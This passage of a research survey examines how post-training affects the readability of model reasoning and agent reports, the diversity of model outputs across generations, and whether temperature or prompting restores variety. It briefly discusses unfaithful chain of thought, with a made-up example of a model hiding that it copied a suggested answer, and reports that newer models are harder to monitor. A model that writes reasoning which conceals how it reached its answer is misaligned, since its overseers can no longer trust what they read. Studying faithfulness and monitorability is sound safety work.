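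Results are less favourable when the readers are weaker models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer portions of reasoning from 12 open models and recorded how often the small models then solved the problem. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less, and the correlation of −0.39 hardly changed after adjusting for length. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy but came 11th out of 12 for helping weaker models. Emmons and colleagues gave the same model 99.7% for legibility, but the two results are compatible because a strong reader can fill in missing steps that a weak one can't. The DeepMind rater did note that GPT-OSS sometimes left out the derivation of its answer.

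Roytburg and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the best-performing models rank lowest for helping weaker models. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first for helping weaker models, while DeepSeek R1 ranked fourth in accuracy and third for helping. The 12 models also differ in size, data and training, so the correlation can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference. And a person may not want to read text that helps a small model. R1 and Kimi K2 wrote thousands of tokens per problem, with a lot of repetition and backtracking.

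### Readable reasoning and faithful reasoning

A readable chain of thought may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. For example, suppose a user asks how many more tablets a patient may take today and mentions that a neighbour thinks the answer is one. The model might write "The limit is four and she has taken three, so one remains" when it actually copied the neighbour's number. That explanation is clear and correct but unfaithful. Conversely, a mix of English and Chinese that guided the calculation would be faithful, though hard to read.

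Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, since researchers cannot yet fully interpret a model's internal computation. Their legibility and coverage scores leave it out. The distinction between readability and faithfulness matters most to people who monitor reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat the two as separate requirements for such monitoring, and recent developer reports show why. According to their survey, Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning remains legible but that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitoring works for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. A model that writes out less of its reasoning is harder to monitor,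 but its answers are not necessarily harder to read.

### Reports by agents

A more specific complaint is about agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. After working for an hour, an agent may write a report that only someone who had watched it work could understand. Sullivan and Koller give an example of what users call "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge." They note that some users now tell agents to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted vocabulary and grammar for technical documents, and that others have built tools to translate Claudish.

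Users also describe reports in which the model argues against a claim the reader has never seen, usually because the claim appeared in an earlier draft. Suppose a clinic asks an agent why its appointment reminders arrive late. In its first draft, the agent blames the phone company, and a staff member corrects it. The revised report opens with "The delay is real, but the carrier explanation does not hold. The queue is the gate." A manager who didn't see the first draft won't know who blamed the carrier or what "gate" means. The agent should have written that the clinic's server holds all reminders until noon.

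These accounts come from frustrated users, who remember bad reports better than good ones. They don't show how common the problem is or what causes it. One user suspects that developers train agents mainly on code edits, where it is useful to describe a change relative to the previous version. A reward that checks only whether the code works would also not train the agent to write clear reports. Even an AI judge that scored the report might miss the problem if it had read the whole exchange, because it would have the first draft as context. But an agent could also write this way without any effect of RL, simply because its own notes and earlier drafts are still in its input.

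No published reader study seems to settle the question. Such a study would need to have people who had not seen the work read agents' reports from just before and just after an RL stage, then ask them what happened and what they should do next. The 2026 experiments by Sullivan and Koller and by Roytburg and colleagues used language models as readers and tested reasoning texts, not reports. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a legibility score based on how easily a person can follow a model's reasoning, but that score would not cover reports either.

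Lambert offers an economic explanation for poor AI prose in *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He argues that training has to balance many goals, and that good style is harder to measure than most. Combining the preferences of many users removes the quirks that give a writer a voice. The people who produce training data are often paid per item, which discourages them from spending time on a rich or demanding answer. Companies also earn more from mathematics and coding than from prose, so none will give up performance in those areas for slightly better writing. Lambert has worked on training such models, but he does not test these claims.

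Most of his points concern voice, but one suggests that rewards are likely to favour clarity. He says that most ChatGPT users want to take in information quickly, while good writing often takes longer to read. A model trained to satisfy those users could become blander and easier to understand. His argument applies more directly to agents, because he expects that people will never read most of what agents write. If he is right, developers have little commercial reason to improve the average agent's text, although people may use the few pages they do read to decide whether to trust the work.

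## Is less variety a loss once quality is counted?

Some of a base model's variety consists of rambling and mistakes, so training that removes them can lower a diversity score and still help the user. Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the variety Olmo lost on one set of programming problems consisted of wrong programs. Much of the variety that models lose in writing may have been no more useful than those programs.

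*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) found that a tuned model's answers to open-ended questions were less varied but more helpful. The study compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with Meta's tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, on 50 questions that have several reasonable answers. The overlap in vocabulary between answers to the same question (0 means no shared words, 1 means the same words throughout) rose from 0.11 in the base model to 0.34 in the tuned one. GPT-4's average helpfulness rating rose too, from 3.1 to 4.9 out of 5. The base-model answers that contained the most information missing from the tuned model's answers tended to be unhelpful. The tuned model also wrote longer answers, and a single one often covered points that the base model spread across several.

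Prompting alone can produce part of this fall in variety. When the prompt included three sample questions with good answers, the same base model's overlap rose to 0.24 and its helpfulness to 4.3. So more than half of the rise in overlap appeared as soon as the model began to behave like an assistant. Some of the rise may be due to length, since longer answers share more common words whatever their topic. GPT-4 made all the judgements about helpfulness and missing information.

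Some of the similarity between answers comes from the question itself. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, but any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that work and concluded that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains after allowing for this. It also found that the metaphors about time do not fall into two clusters, contrary to the original paper's claim. It leaves open whether the original paper's broader claim is true.

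### Counting distinct good answers

Neither a diversity score nor a quality score shows how many different good answers a user gets. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose a measure that does, which they call effective semantic diversity. One takes *K* answers to a prompt, discards those below a quality threshold, counts the different meanings among the rest, and divides by *K*:

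$$\text{effective semantic diversity}=\frac{\text{different meanings among the answers that pass}}{K}$$

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write ten openings for the lighthouse story.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Different meanings among all ten | 10 | 6 |
| Openings that pass | 3 | 9 |
| Different meanings among those that pass | 3 | 5 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.3 | 0.5 |

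The tuned model does better even though it repeats itself, because it wastes fewer attempts, but the result depends on how many attempts the user makes. If she drew 100 openings from the base model and 30% were still good and all different, she would have 30 ideas. A tuned model that could produce only five ideas would still give her five. But to get the 30, she would have to read and reject 70 bad openings.

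Shypula and colleagues first applied the measure to programs, where a computer can check both quality and meaning. They adapted 108 competition problems so that each described the input, such as a list of number pairs, without saying what to compute. A program passed if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as having the same meaning if they gave the same outputs on every test. These checks require no subjective judgment, but the quality threshold is low, because a program that returns its input unchanged would pass.

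Shypula and colleagues tested base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and versions that Ai2 and Meta had tuned with SFT, DPO or RL. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem in each of three prompt formats. The researchers report differences as effect sizes (the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation) and treat anything above 0.8 as large. From SFT to RL, effective semantic diversity rose by 2.49, while variety of program structure fell by 2.43, variety of wording by 1.20 and embedding distance by 2.29. A researcher using only the last three measures would have concluded that training had made the model less useful for generating ideas.

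Most of the gain came from the preference-tuned models writing more programs that worked. Among working programs alone, they produced more duplicates than the SFT models, as in the lighthouse example. The gain also can't be attributed to RL alone, because the RL models had already gone through DPO, and the difference in effective semantic diversity between DPO and RL models was small and not statistically significant.

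For stories, no program can check quality or meaning, so GPT-4.1 mini rated both. The score for a pair of stories is

$$d = v_1\,v_2\,(1-s)$$

where *v* is a story's quality and *s* is the similarity of the pair, all between 0 and 1. Quality enters twice. If it rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the score is multiplied by 2.25, so the difference between the stories can fall by more than half without lowering the result.

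Shypula and colleagues report that preference tuning greatly increased effective diversity in stories too, but their raw scores do not clearly show this. The table gives averages over the three prompt formats for Llama 3.1 8B and Ai2's Tülu 3 versions of it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Quality | Difference between stories | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
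| SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| RL | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |

SFT doubled the base model's effective diversity. In the preference training that followed, gains in quality and losses of variety almost cancelled out. The 70-billion-parameter models show the same pattern, scoring 19.4 after SFT and 18.1 after RL. Meta's tuned version of the 8B model scored 4.0, less than half the base model's score, so post-training does not always increase effective diversity. On this evidence, preference training leaves a user with about as much useful variety in stories as SFT did, provided that she agrees with the judge about quality and gives it the same weight it has in the formula.

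### When variety is part of the task

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models on tasks where a predictable answer is a bad one. They compared the Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's tuned versions and three stages of Tülu 3. In the simplest task, each model repeatedly picked a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and by a standard statistical measure, their choices were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. Invalid answers can't explain the base model's advantage, because West and Potts excluded them and every model gave few.

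The smaller tuned models chose numbers less evenly than the base model, even at temperatures that raised their next-token entropy to at least the base model's level. Much of the added randomness produced invalid outputs. Asking for ten numbers at once spread the choices more evenly, but the tuned models avoided repeats, as people do. Every tuned model most often gave no repeats, whereas truly random sequences of ten most often have three, and only about one in 650 has none.

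The models also played rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game in which the opponent searched one place per round. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and played to beat its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Game | Even random play | Base | SFT | DPO | Full Tülu 3 | Meta's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
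| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 | −33.6 | −50.1 |
| Hiding | 71.4 | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 | −33.6 | −38.0 |

In the hiding game, SFT lowered the score by 45 points, DPO by another 36 and the final RL stage by 3. A completely predictable player would score −100, so RL could have lowered the score further. These losses matter little to someone who needs a random number, since a one-line program can supply it. They matter more for an agent that bargains on a user's behalf. However, West and Potts note that being bad at games like this one may make a model safer, because people often use the strategies these games require in competition and deception.

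Their last task was closer to ordinary writing. Three of the 70-billion-parameter models wrote four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, five per topic, and online workers compared the poems in pairs. The base model won for originality on all four topics, for pleasantness on none and for overall preference on one. Across all the poems, preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

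Three of the five coffee poems by Meta's tuned model begin "Rich aroma fills the air", and all five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". The model serves a user who wants one pleasant verse for a card, but asking for five gives little to choose from. The study covered only 12 contests and very short poems, so it can't show how far this extends to longer work.

### Whose threshold?

The poetry results also show a weakness in any measure that discards low-quality answers first. The base model's median poem ranked between tenth and eleventh out of 15 by preference. A preference threshold would therefore discard most of its poems, possibly including some of the most original.

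In the lighthouse example, the base model lost by three ideas to five. Suppose the judge had rejected three of the base model's openings as odd, such as the advertisement for a keeper, but the user would have kept them. She would count six good ideas, and the base model would win. If the judge gives higher scores to the same familiar phrasing and tidy formatting that reward models do, it will consistently undercount the less conventional model's good ideas. Researchers could test for this by letting the intended users set the threshold and checking whether the ranking changes.

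High quality does not seem to require losing as much variety as training removes. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a model trained for both quality and variety, which used 35% more distinct words than Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 8B and scored higher on quality. That result also depends on an automatic quality score, but it would be hard to explain if training removed only errors.

### Which uses need variety?

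In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue that the apparent trade-off between variety and quality may come partly from defining each the same way for every task. They sort requests into eight types and define what counts as a meaningful difference for each type. For a mathematics problem, it is a different method with the same answer, and for a story, it is a different plot, setting or tone. In a study with 22 people, those who were given these definitions and those who used their own judgement largely agreed on which pairs of answers differed. The study left out mathematics, and people agreed least about creative writing.

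For questions with one correct answer, uniformity is a benefit as long as the model is right, and uniform wording is harmless in itself if the explanation suits the reader. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that models' solutions to programming problems were less varied than human ones but more often correct and efficient. They warn that companies whose programmers all use the same models could end up with the same security flaws, though they did not measure this.

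A person brainstorming alone mainly needs several good ideas from a few attempts. Lower raw diversity may not matter to her, and the programming results suggest that she can end up better off. Lower diversity is more likely to hurt a group. Suppose the nine good openings in the earlier example contain only five distinct ideas, with three openings sharing one idea, two sharing another, two sharing a third, and the last two each having their own. Two people who each pick a good opening at random will then get the same idea about 23% of the time. Padmakumar and He found that essays by different people became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3, which suggests that this kind of overlap happens in practice.

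The case for calling uniformity a loss is clearest in fiction, at least for people who read or write a lot of it. An editor who receives thousands of versions of a model's story about a lighthouse keeper loses something, as does a writer looking for an idea that nobody else has used, but a reader who sees only one version does not. The poetry contests support this, but no long-term study shows how much readers mind.

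Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents need the variety to match that of real people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human choices, asking each model to predict how a group's answers would divide. The basic score is

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where *P* is the human distribution, *Q* is the model's prediction, *U* gives every option an equal share, and TVD is half the sum of the differences between two distributions. (In practice, they average the bottom term over a dataset.) If 70% of people would divert a runaway train and 30% would not, a model that predicts 60–40 scores 50. One that predicts 99–1 gets the majority right and scores −45, worse than assuming an even split.

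The best model at predicting survey answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Tuning improved predictions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where opinion was divided, so uniformity helps on some questions and hurts on others. Hu and colleagues attribute this to tuned models following instructions better but spreading their predictions too narrowly. The tuned models stated percentages in words, which worked much better than reading off their token probabilities. A researcher who instead asks a tuned model the same question a thousand times, as if it were a thousand people, may get much less disagreement than the public would show.

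On contested questions, it matters whether variety appears within one answer or across many. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole range of reasonable views, and distributionally pluralistic if its answers match the spread of views in a population. On 434 contested questions, Lake and colleagues found that the Llama 2 base model usually answered yes or no, while the tuned model more often presented both sides. The tuned model's answers varied less from one attempt to the next, but each contained more views. That is probably an improvement for someone who reads a single answer, unless the evidence favours one side, as it does for a question in the set about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

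When a model is asked for an opinion, such as a book review, however, uniformity is plainly a loss, because a reviewer who praises nearly everything can't help anyone choose a book. Wu and colleagues compared Llama 2 Chat's reviews of 742 books with human reviews. The average sentiment of a book's human reviews ranged from 0 to 1, while the model's averages were mostly above 0.85.

Even a balanced answer depends on someone's choice of which views to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this work, therefore recommends that developers name the population, country or group whose judgements they are trying to represent. An answer that covers the range of opinion in one country may leave out a common view in another, and if millions of people receive that answer, they all miss that view.

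## Have newer generations become more uniform or less readable?

Measurements of models released up to 2026 suggest that many newer models repeat themselves more than their predecessors, though some model families have become less repetitive. There is much less evidence about readability. Successive releases also differ in far more than their reinforcement learning, so comparing them does not show whether it caused a change in style.

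### How many different answers does a user get?

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on requests that different people would answer differently. They wrote 100 of the prompts themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "What's the best car to get in 2023?", and took another 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

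Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on them. To score a model, they use the classifier to compare each new answer with one member of every existing group, and start a new group if it matches none. The score is the final number of groups. This score is approximate, because the classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 other pairs (the paper's appendix gives 71%).

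A second score, utility, also takes quality into account:

$$U=\frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}p^{\,i-1}\,n_i\,u_i$$

Here *u* is the quality of an answer from 1 to 10, *n* is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and *p* is the chance that the user asks for another answer, which the researchers set at 0.8. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2, while one that gives ten different answers of quality 5 scores 5. The quality ratings come from a reward model, so they may favour the same formatting and phrasing as other reward models.

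| Model | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.63 | 5.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.93 | 3.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.77 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.81 | 6.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.24 | 5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 5.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.87 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.39 | 3.20 |

The results table contains little evidence about generations. Google's Gemini Pro went from 1.85 distinct answers in version 1.5 to 2.25 in version 2.0, while its utility fell slightly from 2.73 to 2.64. Smaller models usually gave more distinct answers than larger ones, although the 405B Llama gave more than the 70B one, and GPT-4o (2.88) gave more than GPT-4o Mini (2.65). The smallest Llama had the most distinct answers in its family but the lowest utility, which means much of its variety was of little use. The smallest Gemma had both the most distinct answers and the highest utility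 in its family.

For a human baseline, eight of the paper's authors each answered the 100 handwritten prompts once. Their answers were more varied than eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro. When asked to recommend a car, they named eight different ones, whereas all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so a broader group would probably vary more. But Zhang and colleagues also point out that one person asked repeatedly would probably keep naming the same car.

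*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) compared models' NoveltyBench scores with their scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and found a correlation of −0.32. More capable models tended to be less varied, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in variety between models. The paper also tested models by asking them to list ten nouns as different from one another as possible. GPT-5.4 scored best, yet it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. A newer model can therefore seem more inventive in a single answer even if its answers vary little when the question is repeated.

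### Changes from 2023 to 2026

Finding a trend requires running the same test on several generations. The 2024 benchmark by Guo and colleagues measured wording, sentence structure and meaning separately, but it covered only six models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to successive releases. The researchers took one release per year from 2024 to 2026 in each of five open model families (Gemma, Qwen, Olmo, GLM and Granite) and collected at least 30 answers from each model to 279 open-ended prompts.

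The comparison covered 25 measures of the answers, including meaning, vocabulary, length, use of lists, and stock openings and closings. The distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them, so the newer models repeated themselves more in most respects. Some measures overlap, such as whether an answer has a list and how much of it is a list, so the 17 declines are not all independent. Differences between the five families changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14, so the families did not become more alike overall.

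*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the second result. The researchers gave 68 models, released between March 2023 and July 2026, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. From the earliest group of releases to the latest, the average embedding distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 requests from real users, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers took only one answer per prompt from each model, so their data can't show whether each model also repeated itself more.

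The two papers agree when they use the same kind of measure. Qiu and colleagues also found that the distance between models fell when measured with whole-answer embeddings, by 10.0%, but it rose by 9.6% when they matched answers sentence by sentence. People rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, and the sentence-level measure correlated more strongly with their ratings (0.61) than whole-answer embeddings did (0.42). Newer models from different companies may therefore cover more similar topics but make more different points about them.

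Repetition has not increased on every task. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared research ideas generated by 2025 and 2026 versions of four model families. When the models worked without retrieved papers, average diversity rose slightly, by 0.027. Qwen's ideas became more varied, while those from Nvidia's Nemotron family became less varied.

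Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. Asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. In an older study of American students, 31% of people said it first. Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which is roughly

$$s(a)=-\log_2\big(\text{share of other models' answers that are } a\big)$$

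An answer scores 1 bit if it makes up half of the other models' answers and 3 bits if it makes up an eighth. A low average means that a model usually gives the same answers as the others. The table gives averages for earlier and later models in six lineages.

| Lineage | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.6 Flash: 1.13 |
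| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.5: 1.17 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B: 1.98 | Qwen 3 releases: 1.20 to 1.57 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00; Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324: 1.61 | V3.2: 3.23; V4 Pro: 1.81 |

Across all six, later releases tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.27. But the release order mixes large and small models. When Parikh compared flagships only with flagships and small models only with small ones, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. The decline remained in GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, while scores for Claude's flagships rose because several of its fifth-generation models gave less common answers.

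This score measures agreement with other models, not variety within one model. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.76 partly because it gave the same unusual answer every time, naming gouda as its cheese in all eight attempts.

### Is newer prose harder to read?

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared two generations of models by having them write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles from the headline and the first three words. The older models were early versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral, and the newer ones were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and a later Mistral. The researchers used a detailed computer grammar of English to count the constructions and grammatical types of words in each paragraph. The newer models used a narrower range of both, while the newspaper's own prose hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

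Sentences also became longer and more regular. The older models averaged 18 to 19 tokens per sentence and the newer ones 26 to 30, compared with about 22 for the journalists. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up a third of the journalists' text and more than a third of the older models', but only 1 to 4% of the newer models'. Yet the grammar program handled the newer text more easily, taking 17 to 25 seconds to parse each sentence of 36 to 40 tokens, compared with 24 to 30 for the older models and about 30 for the journalists. That suggests more predictable grammar, but parsing speed is weak evidence of whether a reader can follow the story. A page with almost no short sentences might tire a reader even if every sentence is easy to parse.

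The comparison also cannot separate model generation from training stage, because all the older models were base models and all the newer ones were tuned assistants. The prompts differed too, since the older models continued the text, whereas the newer ones were told to write as a professional journalist and produce a paragraph of several sentences. Those instructions may explain some of the missing fragments and short sentences.

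The best-known evidence of a decline in recent commercial models' writing is an admission by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. At a developer event in January 2026, a questioner passed on complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglected other things (Search Engine Journal, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*).

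Altman had little reason to invent a flaw in his own product, so his answer is good evidence that OpenAI thought the writing had got worse. It also supports the idea that a company may let prose slip while it works on something else. It does not show that reinforcement learning itself degrades prose, because he named no training step in the quoted remarks. OpenAI could have neglected writing by using fewer examples of good prose, testing it less or giving it less weight in the reward, and RL would have caused the decline only in the last case. He also gave no measurements, so the size of the decline is unknown.

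Sam Altman promised that later GPT-5 models would write better than GPT-4.5. In March 2026, he praised GPT-5.4's coding and personality and said that OpenAI had "missed the mark on model personality for awhile," according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says GPT-5.4 is his 'favorite model to talk to'*. Personality is different from clear prose, but *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade*, a LessWrong post, reports that many users also found the model's writing much improved and could now use it for writing and editing tasks that earlier models had failed at. If those users are right, OpenAI improved the prose quickly without giving up the gains in coding, so the two goals need not conflict. However, these are users' impressions, and none of these accounts describes a test of how well readers understood GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the same material.

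### Code that works but reads badly

Programmers make a similar complaint about code. They say early GPT-4 would write a short, clear function with a bug, while newer models write long functions that work but are tedious to read. Asked for a function that subtracts the tablets a clinic patient has taken from the daily limit, a newer model might first check that the limit exists, that it is a number and that the list of doses is not empty, even though the rest of the program already guarantees all three. Some programmers blame RL that rewards code for passing tests, because a missing check can make a program fail and lose the whole reward, while a redundant one barely affects the reward. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on programmers' observations and invented examples.

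Measurements of model-written code are mixed. *code_transformed* (2025) found that every model it tested wrote more complex Python than people did, as measured by the number of separate paths through a program. This fits the complaint, since each extra check adds a path. But most of the models scored better than the human programmers on a standard formula for maintainability. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found model and human code about equally readable. On tasks from real software projects, the models' code got the higher readability score in 51 to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model.

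Agents' code gets worse as they keep extending it. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents worked through 36 problems whose requirements grew in stages. Their code was more redundant than code in well-maintained human projects, and its complexity became concentrated in fewer places. Both problems also grew faster than in the human projects. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved the first versions but did not stop the decline.

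All three papers compare models with people, so they don't show whether newer models write worse code than older ones. Sonar, a company that sells code-analysis software, compared generations and found that a newer model passed more tests on Java assignments but made more severe bugs, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). A related paper from the company found no direct correlation between a model's pass rate and the number of problems in its working solutions. The claim that newer code is harder to read remains an observation, because a program's correctness doesn't determine how readable it is.

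### What else changes between releases

A new release may differ from the previous one in its base model, size and training examples, as well as its rewards. Qiu and colleagues could not hold size or architecture constant in the five model families they studied, and they do not attribute the trends they found to any one factor.

Synthetic data, meaning training examples written by other models or by programs, can introduce a habit by itself. When Parikh asked the 105 models to "pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh then gave the same prompt to checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. The base model never chose the word in 199 answers. It was the most common choice after SFT, at 14%, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL. The SFT data includes synthetic examples of a random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This does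 not prove that those examples caused the habit, but DPO and RL clearly weakened it in this model.

New post-training can also make a model less conventional. DeepSeek V3.2 comes from the same base model as V3-0324, with further training and a new RL recipe, and its surprisal was twice as high (3.23 against 1.61). Part of the difference comes from random sampling, since the gap narrowed to 2.03 against 1.48 at a temperature of 0.

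Default settings can matter about as much as a generation of training. Across 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, Parikh measured an average surprisal of 1.54 with default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off. That gap is about two-thirds as large as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-3.5 had no reasoning mode, so some of the apparent trend in OpenAI's models could come from comparing answers given with and without reasoning. Researchers can't always correct for such settings. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models showed no clear drop in variation, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

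Output format also affects diversity. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that models gave a narrower range of answers in machine-readable formats such as JSON than in ordinary prose. A developer who switches from prose to JSON while upgrading to a new model could mistake the effect of the format for a change in the model.

Finally, companies change the products around their models. In March and April 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the company blamed three changes to the product and none to the model's weights. One, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Another, on March 26, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, so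 the agent continued with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

The third change, made on April 16, was a length limit in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before the user's request. Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final response. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20. The summary does not cover whether the model's reports became harder to understand. But a 100-word limit could easily make an agent leave out background that a reader needs, and a user who received such a report that week could not have known whether the model's training or the length limit was the cause.

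## Can prompting or sampling bring the variety back?

A model that keeps writing the same story may have lost the ability to write others, or it may still be able to write them if prompted differently. Researchers can investigate this without retraining the model by changing the prompt or the way its tokens are sampled.

### Raising the temperature

The temperature *t* changes the probabilities *p*(*x*) of the possible next tokens *x* as follows:

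$$p_t(x)=\frac{p(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^{1/t}}$$

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities of the next token unchanged, and a higher temperature brings them closer together. Suppose a model has written "The keeper lit the" and gives "lamp" a probability of 97.9% and "stove" 2%. The other 0.1% is split equally among 50,000 tokens that make no sense here.

| Temperature | "lamp" | "stove" | Nonsense |
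|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 69.0% | 5.2% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 1.7% | 86.2% |

At a temperature of 1.5, "stove" is more than twice as likely as before, but a quarter of the choices are nonsense. At 2, "stove" is less likely than it was at the start, because the nonsense tokens together have gained so much probability. Sampling software can discard the least likely tokens, which keeps out much of the nonsense but adds no new options.

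Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) show in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that this pattern is common. They distinguish precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible as real text, from recall, the share of the range of real text that the model covers. They analyse a simplified model that gives too little probability to some acceptable tokens and a small probability to unacceptable ones. If the vocabulary is much larger than the set of acceptable tokens, as it usually is in language, recall falls once the temperature passes a certain point. Typically it rises at first, then drops below its level at a temperature of 1. They conclude that developers should train a model for coverage and then lower the temperature when precision matters more.

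Temperature also acts on one token at a time, while the idea for a story affects hundreds of them. A temperature high enough to change a model's usual plot would also make the rest of its wording more random. This may be why text-davinci-002's answers turned into nonsense at a temperature of 1.9 without first becoming more varied.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then asked it 200 times. It answered A every time. On some tasks of this kind, the log probabilities of the top two tokens differed by more than 14, which makes the first over a million times as likely as the second. Sampling at temperature *t* divides this gap by *t*. A 70–30 split has a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so reaching it would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI allows a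 maximum of 2, at which the first token is still about 1,100 times as likely as the second.

### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the request can work better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who attribute much of the loss of variety to raters' preference for familiar text, propose a method called verbalized sampling:

1. The prompt asks for five possible answers, each with a numerical probability. It tells the model to sample them from the full range of answers, or only from unusual ones with a probability below 0.10.
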